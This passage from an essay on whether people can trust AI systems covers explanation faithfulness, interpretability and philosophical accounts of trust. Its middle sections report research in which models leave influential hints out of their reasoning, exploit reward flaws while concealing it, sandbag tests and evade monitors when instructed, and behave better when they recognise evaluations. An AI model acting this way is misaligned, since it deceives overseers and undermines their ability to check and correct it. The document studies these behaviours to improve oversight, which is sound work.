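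People can also rely on an AI system's explanation instead of checking the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who used an AI system to check factual claims and could consult both its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the system more used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence slightly less (−0.29). These correlations are weak, and distrust may have prompted the checking, as it did for one participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". They still suggest that the people most likely to read an explanation are not the most likely to check it against the evidence.

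*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining them closely, and so rely too much on the system. The paper hypothesizes that such explanations help more when a user trusts the system too little. If that is right, the vendor should perhaps show the manager an explanation when she is about to reject sound advice, rather than every time.

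### Asking a language model why

A language model can explain its decisions in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions, so its explanations seem much more like a colleague's. If it explains that it approved a payment because the bank details matched the firm's records, a manager will expect it to stop a payment whose details don't match.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its other answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will infer that it would say penguins can fly too. The researchers collected new questions whose answers followed from a model's explanation, and measured how often the model answered as people expected. On yes-or-no questions of fact, GPT-4 did so 81 to 84 per cent of the time. In one case where it didn't, it explained that a bacon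 sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork isn't commonly eaten there, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were, meaning whether they were factually correct and made sense. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02). Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more predictive.

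A score of about 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how well people predict the answers with no explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* made that comparison, and its 28 participants did only slightly better with explanations. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a standard that applied directly to the new question, but some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a detail that turned out not to matter.

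Newer work is more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a slightly different patient, both with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

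(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, if an explanation raises predictors' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, it achieves a third of the possible improvement (0.10/0.30). The explanations of the 18 models achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement. In the study with 28 people, the rise from 61 to 63 per cent was about 5 per cent of the possible improvement. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the study with 28 people used GPT-4 and different questions. The newer study also used AI models as predictors, so it doesn't show that people would benefit as much.

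Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently better, which suggests that they do draw on such information, but the advantage was small. Depending on the model family, the substitutes produced 88 to 95 per cent as much improvement as the model's own explanations. Most of the benefit apparently came from giving a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model could do about as well.

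Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that every predictor got the new case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men. A preference for sparing women would fit both decisions, but nothing in its explanation suggested one.

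### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still help people predict what the model will do. Faithfulness is especially important for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who reads a faithful chain of thought may catch a bad decision before the model acts on it.

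Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons for an answer, so they test its explanations by giving it a reason to change its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the model mentioned it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer D. A 2025 study by Anthropic used six types of hint, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six on 12 models that their developers had released for anyone to run.

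| Study | Model | Changed answers in which the model mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 7% |
| Young, lowest of 12 models | Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% |
| Young, highest of 12 models | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% |

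Reasoning models mentioned the hints much more often than ordinary language models did, but most still failed to mention many of them. How often models mentioned a hint also depended on its type. When a user merely replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the models that changed their answers almost never gave this as the reason. Young also reports that in Anthropic's study, models that learned during training to exploit hints for rewards mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

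The exact percentages are uncertain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models can give different answers to the same question from one run to the next, so a single run can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers for unrelated reasons 1 to 5 per cent of the time, while the hints used in their tests changed 10 to 30 per cent of answers. With a weak hint and an erratic model, up to half of the switches could have been unrelated to the hint, and the model would have been right not to mention it. Young reports that different ways of classifying the same responses changed the overall rate by up to 13 percentage points.

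Training may partly explain the omissions. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses as if it were rewarding a model during training, and it gave higher scores to responses that left out the hint. Developers have often trained ordinary language models with rewards for the whole response, while DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers rather than the reasoning that led to them. A model rewarded for explanations that read well may learn to leave out whatever reads badly. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was standing in for the systems that developers use to score responses in training.

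Users' ability to judge a system also depends on how much of its output they see. Young counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because the output can mention a hint without indicating that the model followed it. Still, if the vendor shows the manager only a summary, she may miss a mention of something that influenced the answer.

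Developers monitor a model's written reasoning because it can expose misbehaviour even when it is incomplete. But this monitoring may be becoming less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and the monitors sometimes missed sabotage that it carried out at OpenAI's request.

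OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But if a model writes fewer incriminating things, its developer can't tell from the writing alone whether the model did less wrong or left more out. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, and examining their internal computations is one candidate.

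The design of future models could make their reasoning harder to read. Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

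### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

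Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases infer a plausible reason and report it. They noted that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same reasons as the people who were in it. The swapped explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study suggest something similar about models, since another model's explanation of a decision was nearly as informative as the model's own. People are sometimes right about their reasons, and a clerk who has just compared two account numbers can probably report correctly that they didn't match. But a test that plants a hidden influence would reveal wrong explanations from both people and machines.

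The colleague's explanation of why he held back a payment can make the manager trust him more even if it is wrong. One reason is that, as Peters points out, explanations can commit people to acting as they say they do. Suppose the colleague rang suppliers about new bank details 70 per cent of the time before he said that he always did, and 95 per cent of the time afterwards. His report was false, but she can rely on him more because he made it.

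She also learns from his explanation what he accepts as a good reason. If she thinks ringing the supplier isn't enough, she can argue with him, and he may change how he handles every later payment.

A model's explanation doesn't obviously commit it to anything. GPT-5.2 went against the principle it had just stated, but it wasn't breaking its word as a person would, because the researchers had it answer each case separately and the principle wasn't in the text it read for the second case. Within a single conversation, the model reads its earlier explanation before replying, which may keep its later answers consistent with it. If it handles the next payment in a new conversation, the explanation is gone unless somebody has saved it.

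If the system tells the manager that it always confirms new bank details by phone, the vendor could save that statement in the instructions the system reads before every payment. This might change what the system does, much as the colleague's statement did for the colleague. But it would be an order rather than a promise, and the system might not always follow it. The manager could test this by running the same hundred emails with and without the statement and counting the phone calls. If the number doesn't change, she has no reason to treat the system's explanation as a commitment, however sensible it sounds.

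## Whether examining a model's internals can do the work of empathy

The manager can't rely on the payment system's account of how it decides, but the vendor could look inside the system. A computer can record every number a language model calculates while producing an answer, then rerun the calculation with any of those numbers changed to see what happens. Nobody can do that with a colleague's brain. If researchers could work out from those numbers what makes the system approve a payment, the manager would have evidence about the Friday email without having to imagine the system's point of view or believe what it writes.

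Mechanistic interpretability attempts this. It studies a network's internal computations and tests conclusions about them by intervening.

### From numbers to concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these lists but can't interpret them directly, because a single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Models seem to represent more concepts than there are numbers in each list, which researchers call superposition.

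To separate the concepts, researchers rewrite each list as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the recorded list and b is a constant. Each feature has a fixed list of numbers d_i, called its direction, and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. For any one token, nearly all the f_i are zero. A common way to find the directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from only a few active features.

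Suppose a layer had two numbers, and the features were a supplier's name (1, 0), a date (0, 1) and a change of bank details (0.6, 0.8). With b at zero, activations of (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of "supplier's name" plus 1.6 of "date", or 2 of "change of bank details". The method produces the second reading because it needs only one feature. That is a reasonable guess, but the email might have mentioned a supplier and a date instead.

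Researchers label a feature by looking at texts in which it is active. They then test the label by changing the feature and seeing what the model does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and features they had labelled "Texas" became active before it answered "Austin". When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use Texas as an intermediate step, although they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

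The last step is to trace how features affect one another and the output. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that uses 30 million features to imitate parts of the original, and graphed how the features influenced one another. The replacement is imperfect, so each graph is a hypothesis that they had to test on the original model.

In one medical case, researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked a model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor could recognise the original reasoning, and the changed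 answer is evidence that this reasoning affected the model's first suggestion.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another, which works like a memorised table, used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

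When researchers asked the model how it had got its answer to the sum, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. They traced its answer again in that conversation and found the same features as before. The model's explanation did not match how it had added the numbers, because it had learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. A person who tried to predict the model's answer by doing the sum herself would get the right answer but have the same wrong idea of how the model reached it.

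The method matters when it fails in some cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez on a tiny model that adds five-digit numbers. They worked out how it did this and showed that it failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through four more columns. For this to happen, the last digits must add up to at least 10, and each of the other four pairs must add up to exactly 9. With random digits, the chance is

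0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045,

or about one sum in 22,000. A tester who tried 3,000 random sums would have an 87 per cent chance of never meeting one, but someone who knew how the model handled carries could go straight to them.

Larger models have limits of this kind too. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models predict a carry from only the next digit of each number. This works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more than two.

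The manager wants a similar description for the Friday email, one that tells her which untested payments the system's method is likely to get wrong. A model can also use the same mechanism in unexpected contexts, which gives some reason to extend a finding to new cases. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation. The journal's volume number was 36, and counting 36 volumes from 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998.

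But different models may add in different ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. This may partly agree with Lindsey and colleagues' findings, since a position on a helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle. Still, researchers who explained one version of the payment system would have to check whether the explanation held after an update.

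Examining a model's internals might also fail to explain its behavior at all. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Searching for hidden aims

Knowing how a model adds doesn't reveal what it is disposed to do when nobody is checking. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover such a disposition. One team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers during training, and not to reveal that it did so. Other teams then had to find out what was wrong with the model without being told how it had been trained. They could use tests of behaviour, interpretability tools and the training data.

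Three of the four investigating teams succeeded. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. The experiment can't show how much those tools contributed, because there were only four teams and the successful ones also had training data.

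In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

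The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58.0 per cent, with a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. This tool didn't look inside the target. Five tools that read or changed the target's activations had mixed effects.

| How the target model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools on the success rate |
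|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Within 1 point of no change |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Some tools made the investigator less successful, even though it could have ignored them. The most harmful was honesty steering, which pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them, so its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

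The investigator didn't always follow up useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. The sparse autoencoder helped more with a model that was hostile to AI regulation. The investigator identified this hostility in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder. Two of the tools that didn't look inside the model raised the number to 15. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools.

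An internal tool can also appear to help when questioning the model would have revealed just as much. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate what such tools add from what questioning reveals. The researchers trained 720 small models to answer yes or no by following a hidden rule about ten facts. A rule might, for example, permit a forbidden action only when oversight was low and logging was off. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and others learned to give a false one that cited entirely different facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

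When the models' explanations of their own decisions were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, the best internal tools, which measured how strongly the final decision responded to each fact, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and feature tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the decisions the investigator has already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's readings, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. For the best possible investigator, the gain in accuracy from having W is at least zero and at most

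√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that the readings carry about the decision beyond what the investigator already has. (It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the readings add 0.005 nats, the gain can't exceed √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If they add nothing, neither does the tool, however impressive its pictures look. Real investigators can do worse than this ideal one, as the false confessions showed.

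Results also depend on which fault researchers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes clinical models with hidden biases about patients. Three internal tools helped an investigator find biases about race, but steering made the investigator worse at finding biases about age.

### What a model represents but doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that needs no dictionary of learned features. It translates a model's activations into words the model is inclined to use, whether or not it ends up writing them. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

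J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

which is the average effect of a small change in the activations at that layer on the activations at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ, and then applying the step by which the model normally turns its final activations into words, produces a ranked list of words.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared as it counted. They also found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in its scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that tended to write malicious code.

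This method can also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists, and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that were otherwise hidden. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, draws on related work by Anthropic in which the simple method of adding a chosen direction to the activations dealt with a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of evaluation better than more complex methods did.

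Suppressing a model's recognition of tests could make test results more informative. The model in the earlier example misbehaved in 8 per cent of real cases but only 1 per cent of tests, because it recognised most of the tests. If researchers could remove this recognition completely and change nothing else, the model would misbehave in 10 per cent of tests, its rate whenever it doesn't suspect a test. Slightly overstating the danger in this way would be much better than missing most of it. But removing a sense that something is fictional might alter a model's behaviour in other ways. To rule this out, researchers would need to remove unrelated representations of similar strength and check that this didn't have the same effect.

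Unless researchers extend it, the lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Much of what a model does doesn't involve the representations the lens reads. According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts without them, but could no longer do more complex reasoning. If the payment system approved routine invoices without using these representations, the lens might show nothing about why.

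The method is new, and most of the evidence comes from the company whose models it examines. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache give an outside view in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Anthropic while the work was in progress, and Anthropic changed its report partly in response. Such scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

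### What a clean result is worth

Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives a well-known argument for examining a model's internals. Developers don't write a language model's rules by hand, so training could produce a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. A model with that tendency could behave well whenever people were watching. He compares relying on its outward behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

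Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for it to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but he worried that AI might advance so quickly that even this would be too late. He also expected interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage. The comparisons from 2026 suggest that the tools still need much improvement, since they often failed to find faults that researchers had planted in much weaker models.

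Nanda accepts that outward behaviour can mislead but doubts that interpretability can make up for this. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that its defenders hold tests of behaviour to a standard that their own methods don't meet. Researchers' tools miss some features and mislabel others. Models may contain many untidy, half-learned rules that no simple explanation covers. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that researchers couldn't read with these tools. Above all, someone who searches a model for signs of deception and finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

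How much a clean result is worth depends on how often the search would succeed. Suppose that 10 per cent of models like this one have a hidden aim, and that an internal examination finds 60 per cent of those aims and raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the other models. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden aim is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045.

A clean result more than halves the chance that the model has a hidden aim, but leaves it at 4.5 per cent. An alarm would raise it to 57 per cent. For a clean result to lower the chance to 0.1 per cent, the examination would have to find more than 99 per cent of hidden aims. This fits Nanda's view that interpretability is more promising for showing that a model is misaligned than for showing that it isn't.

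A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, no explanation yet accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny part of a model it covered. Nanda added that features people think they understand could still carry information nobody had noticed, for example in exactly how strongly they are active. The proposal would therefore need a stricter kind of understanding than researchers have now.

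Nanda would still use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards that fail in different ways. If tests of behaviour miss half of all hidden aims and internal examination misses 40 per cent, the two together miss 20 per cent, as long as their failures are unrelated. They could miss up to 40 per cent if the aims that best evade the tests are also the hardest to see inside the model.

Nanda's own team has moved away from the more ambitious methods. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control* in March 2025, he discussed the team's negative results for sparse autoencoders, which cast doubt on their practical usefulness. By December the team had given up trying to understand models completely and was choosing problems on which it could measure whether a method helped. In the 2026 comparisons, Sheshadri and colleagues also found little benefit from sparse autoencoders overall,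 although they helped in the case of the model hostile to regulation, and Zhong and colleagues found no reliable benefit.

Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he now favours simpler tools called probes. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. This takes little enough computation to run on every payment. But to train a probe that recognises scams, the vendor would need examples of scams, and the probe might miss a kind of scam that wasn't among them.

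### Testing the tools

An interpretability tool is another system whose results someone has to trust. If the vendor reports that a scan found nothing suspicious, the manager needs to know how well the scan works. If the vendor says the scan passed its tests, she can ask whether those tests resembled her case. This could continue indefinitely, with each method needing another to validate it.

Researchers ultimately test interpretability tools against a model's behaviour. For example, they check a feature's label by changing the feature and looking at what the model does. This doesn't by itself support Shen's view that people can decide whether to trust a system without interpretability, because people also check other instruments against what they can already observe. They can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then use it to measure temperatures they have no other way of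 knowing. The regress of checking each tool with another stops if researchers can check a tool where they know the answer and have good reason to think it works the same way elsewhere.

Researchers do have models where they know the answer, because they planted the behaviour themselves. The second condition is harder to meet. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary with how researchers trained a model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. Planting a behaviour through brief training tends to leave unusually clear traces. A tool could find every planted fault and still miss one that developed gradually throughout training, because of the same distribution shift that makes test results unreliable.

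Researchers can avoid that assumption for very small models. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied models that read several numbers and output the largest. It used an understanding of how the models work to prove a minimum level of accuracy.

Suppose a model is meant to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Someone could prove how accurate it is by running all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, combinations. A shorter proof might use the fact that the model gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. A simplified version would compare the weights for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers. If the larger number always got enough weight to outweigh three smaller ones, and the model copied all 64 numbers correctly, it would have to be right on every combination. That takes 2,080 checks instead of nearly 17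 million.

In general, a program called a verifier takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and calculates a bound on the model's performance that holds even in the worst case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs. A bad explanation might only allow the verifier to prove something true but useless, such as that the model is right at least 5 per cent of the time. So people need to trust the verifier and the definition of the task, but not the explanation.

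A proof about a model has to assume that errors from the parts nobody can explain combine in the most damaging way. Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 10 points, and 100 unexplained parts can each change that lead by 0.2. Together they could reduce it by 20 points, so the proof fails. But if their effects are in random directions, they will typically change the lead by only about 2 points, and the model will still be right. Gross and colleagues call these errors "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to such proofs.

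They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. This could work for ordinary invoices, but a criminal who can try many emails may find one where the errors add up instead of cancelling out. The models they studied also had only one layer and lacked components found in ordinary language models. A bound on accuracy applies to a particular set of cases, so the manager would still have to specify which payments she expected and what the system should do with them, and nobody knows how to do that for every possible email.

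### How interpretability compares with empathy

Both methods give people a model of something whose workings they can't see directly, but they get it in very different ways.

| | Empathy | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | The observer's own mind | Recordings of the system and experiments on it |
| Need for likeness | The two minds must work in similar ways | None, except that people need concepts they can use as labels |
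| Coverage | Rough predictions about almost any situation someone can imagine | Detailed accounts of some answers |
| Resistance to deception | Weak, since a con artist can fake the signs | Probably stronger, but training can change what the tools detect |
| How people check it | Compare predictions with what the other person does or reports | Intervene, look for planted faults, or prove a bound for a tiny model |

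Interpretability's clearest advantage over empathy is that researchers don't have to be like the model they study. If Priya misjudges Martin because he weighs things differently from her, learning more about his finances won't help, whereas researchers who misunderstand a model can run another experiment. They may still struggle with a feature that matches no human concept, or give it a familiar name that hides how it differs, much as Priya might assume that Martin sees debt the way she does.

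Empathy covers more situations than examining a model's internals does. In a few seconds, and without seeing the email, the manager can form some idea of how her colleague would react on a Friday afternoon. Researchers examining the payment system would usually need to write the email first, and if the rate for Claude 3.5 Haiku held, they would get a satisfying explanation only about a quarter of the time. But the manager's prediction may be wrong, and people are poor judges of how accurate such predictions are.

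Deception is harder to compare between people and models. A con artist can control his face and words but presumably has much less control over his brain. It may likewise be easier for a model to write something misleading than to disguise its computations. But developers can change those computations through training, sometimes without meaning to. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal representations. Removing these words from the representations largely undid the improvement, so they seem to have affected the model's behaviour in this case. Training that rewarded a model only for reassuring readings of its internals might produce the same words without the better behaviour.

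That experiment is also relevant to whether a model's explanation can commit it to anything, as a colleague's can. Training the model in what to say about its conduct also changed the conduct, which is a little like a person living up to the reasons she gives. But the developers made this change through further training, while a colleague can make it on her own in the middle of a conversation.

The vendor could give the manager something closer to her knowledge of her colleague by tracing how the system handles a few hundred emails with new bank details. Suppose researchers find a feature that becomes active when the details don't match the firm's records, and the system stops the payment. If suppressing the feature makes the system pay, and activating it makes the system stop payment of a genuine invoice, the manager has a reason to expect the system to stop the payment requested in the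 Friday email too, whatever excuse the scammer gives for the hurry. She would learn little about how the system handles a scam in which the criminal poses as a new supplier, because the firm would have no earlier details to compare.

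## Whether well-founded confidence in a machine is trust

Suppose the vendor does everything the manager could reasonably ask. It tests the system on thousands of scam emails that outsiders wrote to fool it. Its researchers trace how the system compares new bank details with the firm's records, and show that disabling this comparison makes the system pay the scammers. The manager now has good reason to expect the system to stop the Friday email, perhaps better reason than she has to expect the same of her colleague. She lets the system handle the payments and stops checking them.

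The manager is counting on the system and could lose money if it fails, which is enough for trust on Gambetta's account. Those who follow Baier in separating trust from reliance require something more. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the debate about what that might be, treating trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as good will, commitment or responsibility. Tests and interpretability can show that she is right to rely on the system, but similar evidence could show that she is right to rely on a lock, which has none of these qualities.

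### Ryan's argument

The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can't trust AI systems. As Durán and Pozzi present it, his argument comes to this:

1. Trusting something takes more than expecting it to perform well. The truster must also count on its motives, or be able to hold it responsible for doing what it ought to do.
2. AI systems have no such motives and can't bear moral responsibility.
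3. So people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them.

Ryan reaches the first premise by comparing three accounts of trust. Suppose someone tells a friend a secret. On the affective account, he trusts her to keep it because she cares about him, rather than because she would get into trouble for telling. On the normative account, he trusts her because she ought to keep it, and he can blame her if she doesn't. On the rational choice account, he only judges that she will probably keep it. An AI system could satisfy the last account, but Ryan thinks that account describes reliance rather than trust. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the term.

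Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) points out that critics like him think calling an AI system untrustworthy is as much of a mistake as calling it trustworthy, rather like saying that a number is blue.

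Kant's neighbours and the detective who lends money to Victor both predict someone well without trusting him, which supports the first premise. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues try to explain trust without motives, by defining it in terms of how much we monitor what we rely on. A doctor who starts using a diagnostic program keeps checking how well it does, and she trusts it once she is satisfied and stops checking. Durán and Pozzi reply that people can also merely rely on things without monitoring them. Most people never test the lift they take to work, and it would be odd to say that this alone makes their reliance trust.

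Georg Starke and colleagues dispute the second premise. They think AI systems have minimal agency, and compare them to the Berlin key, which a tenant can't take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps keep the building secure, so they count it as an agent in a weak sense. But agency this weak doesn't help the manager, because the key has no interest in whether burglars get in and can't be blamed if they do.

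However, Ryan's conclusion has an awkward consequence, which Viehoff (2023) describes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*: if people can trust only agents, their ability to *distrust* anything else is also limited. The manager could still call the payment system unreliable. But distrust usually involves moral criticism as well, and she might want to criticise the system morally if it quietly favours suppliers who pay the vendor a commission. A defender of Ryan can answer that she should direct that criticism at the vendor.

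### Doing what it is for

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reject the first premise. On their account, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and it can have obligations because it has a function. A heart should pump blood because that is its function, even though it has no motives. Likewise, a diagnostic system should recognise tumours, and it is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to do so under normal conditions and in the way its designers intended.

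Kelp and Simion point out that people constantly talk about trusting their cars and distrusting a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who thinks that people can trust only agents has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken. Kelp and Simion also have a practical reason to want an account that covers AI. Some systems diagnose certain cancers better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to rely on them. The first point is reasonable evidence about how people use the word "trust". The second shows that patients would benefit from confidence in such a system, whether philosophers call that confidence trust or reliance.

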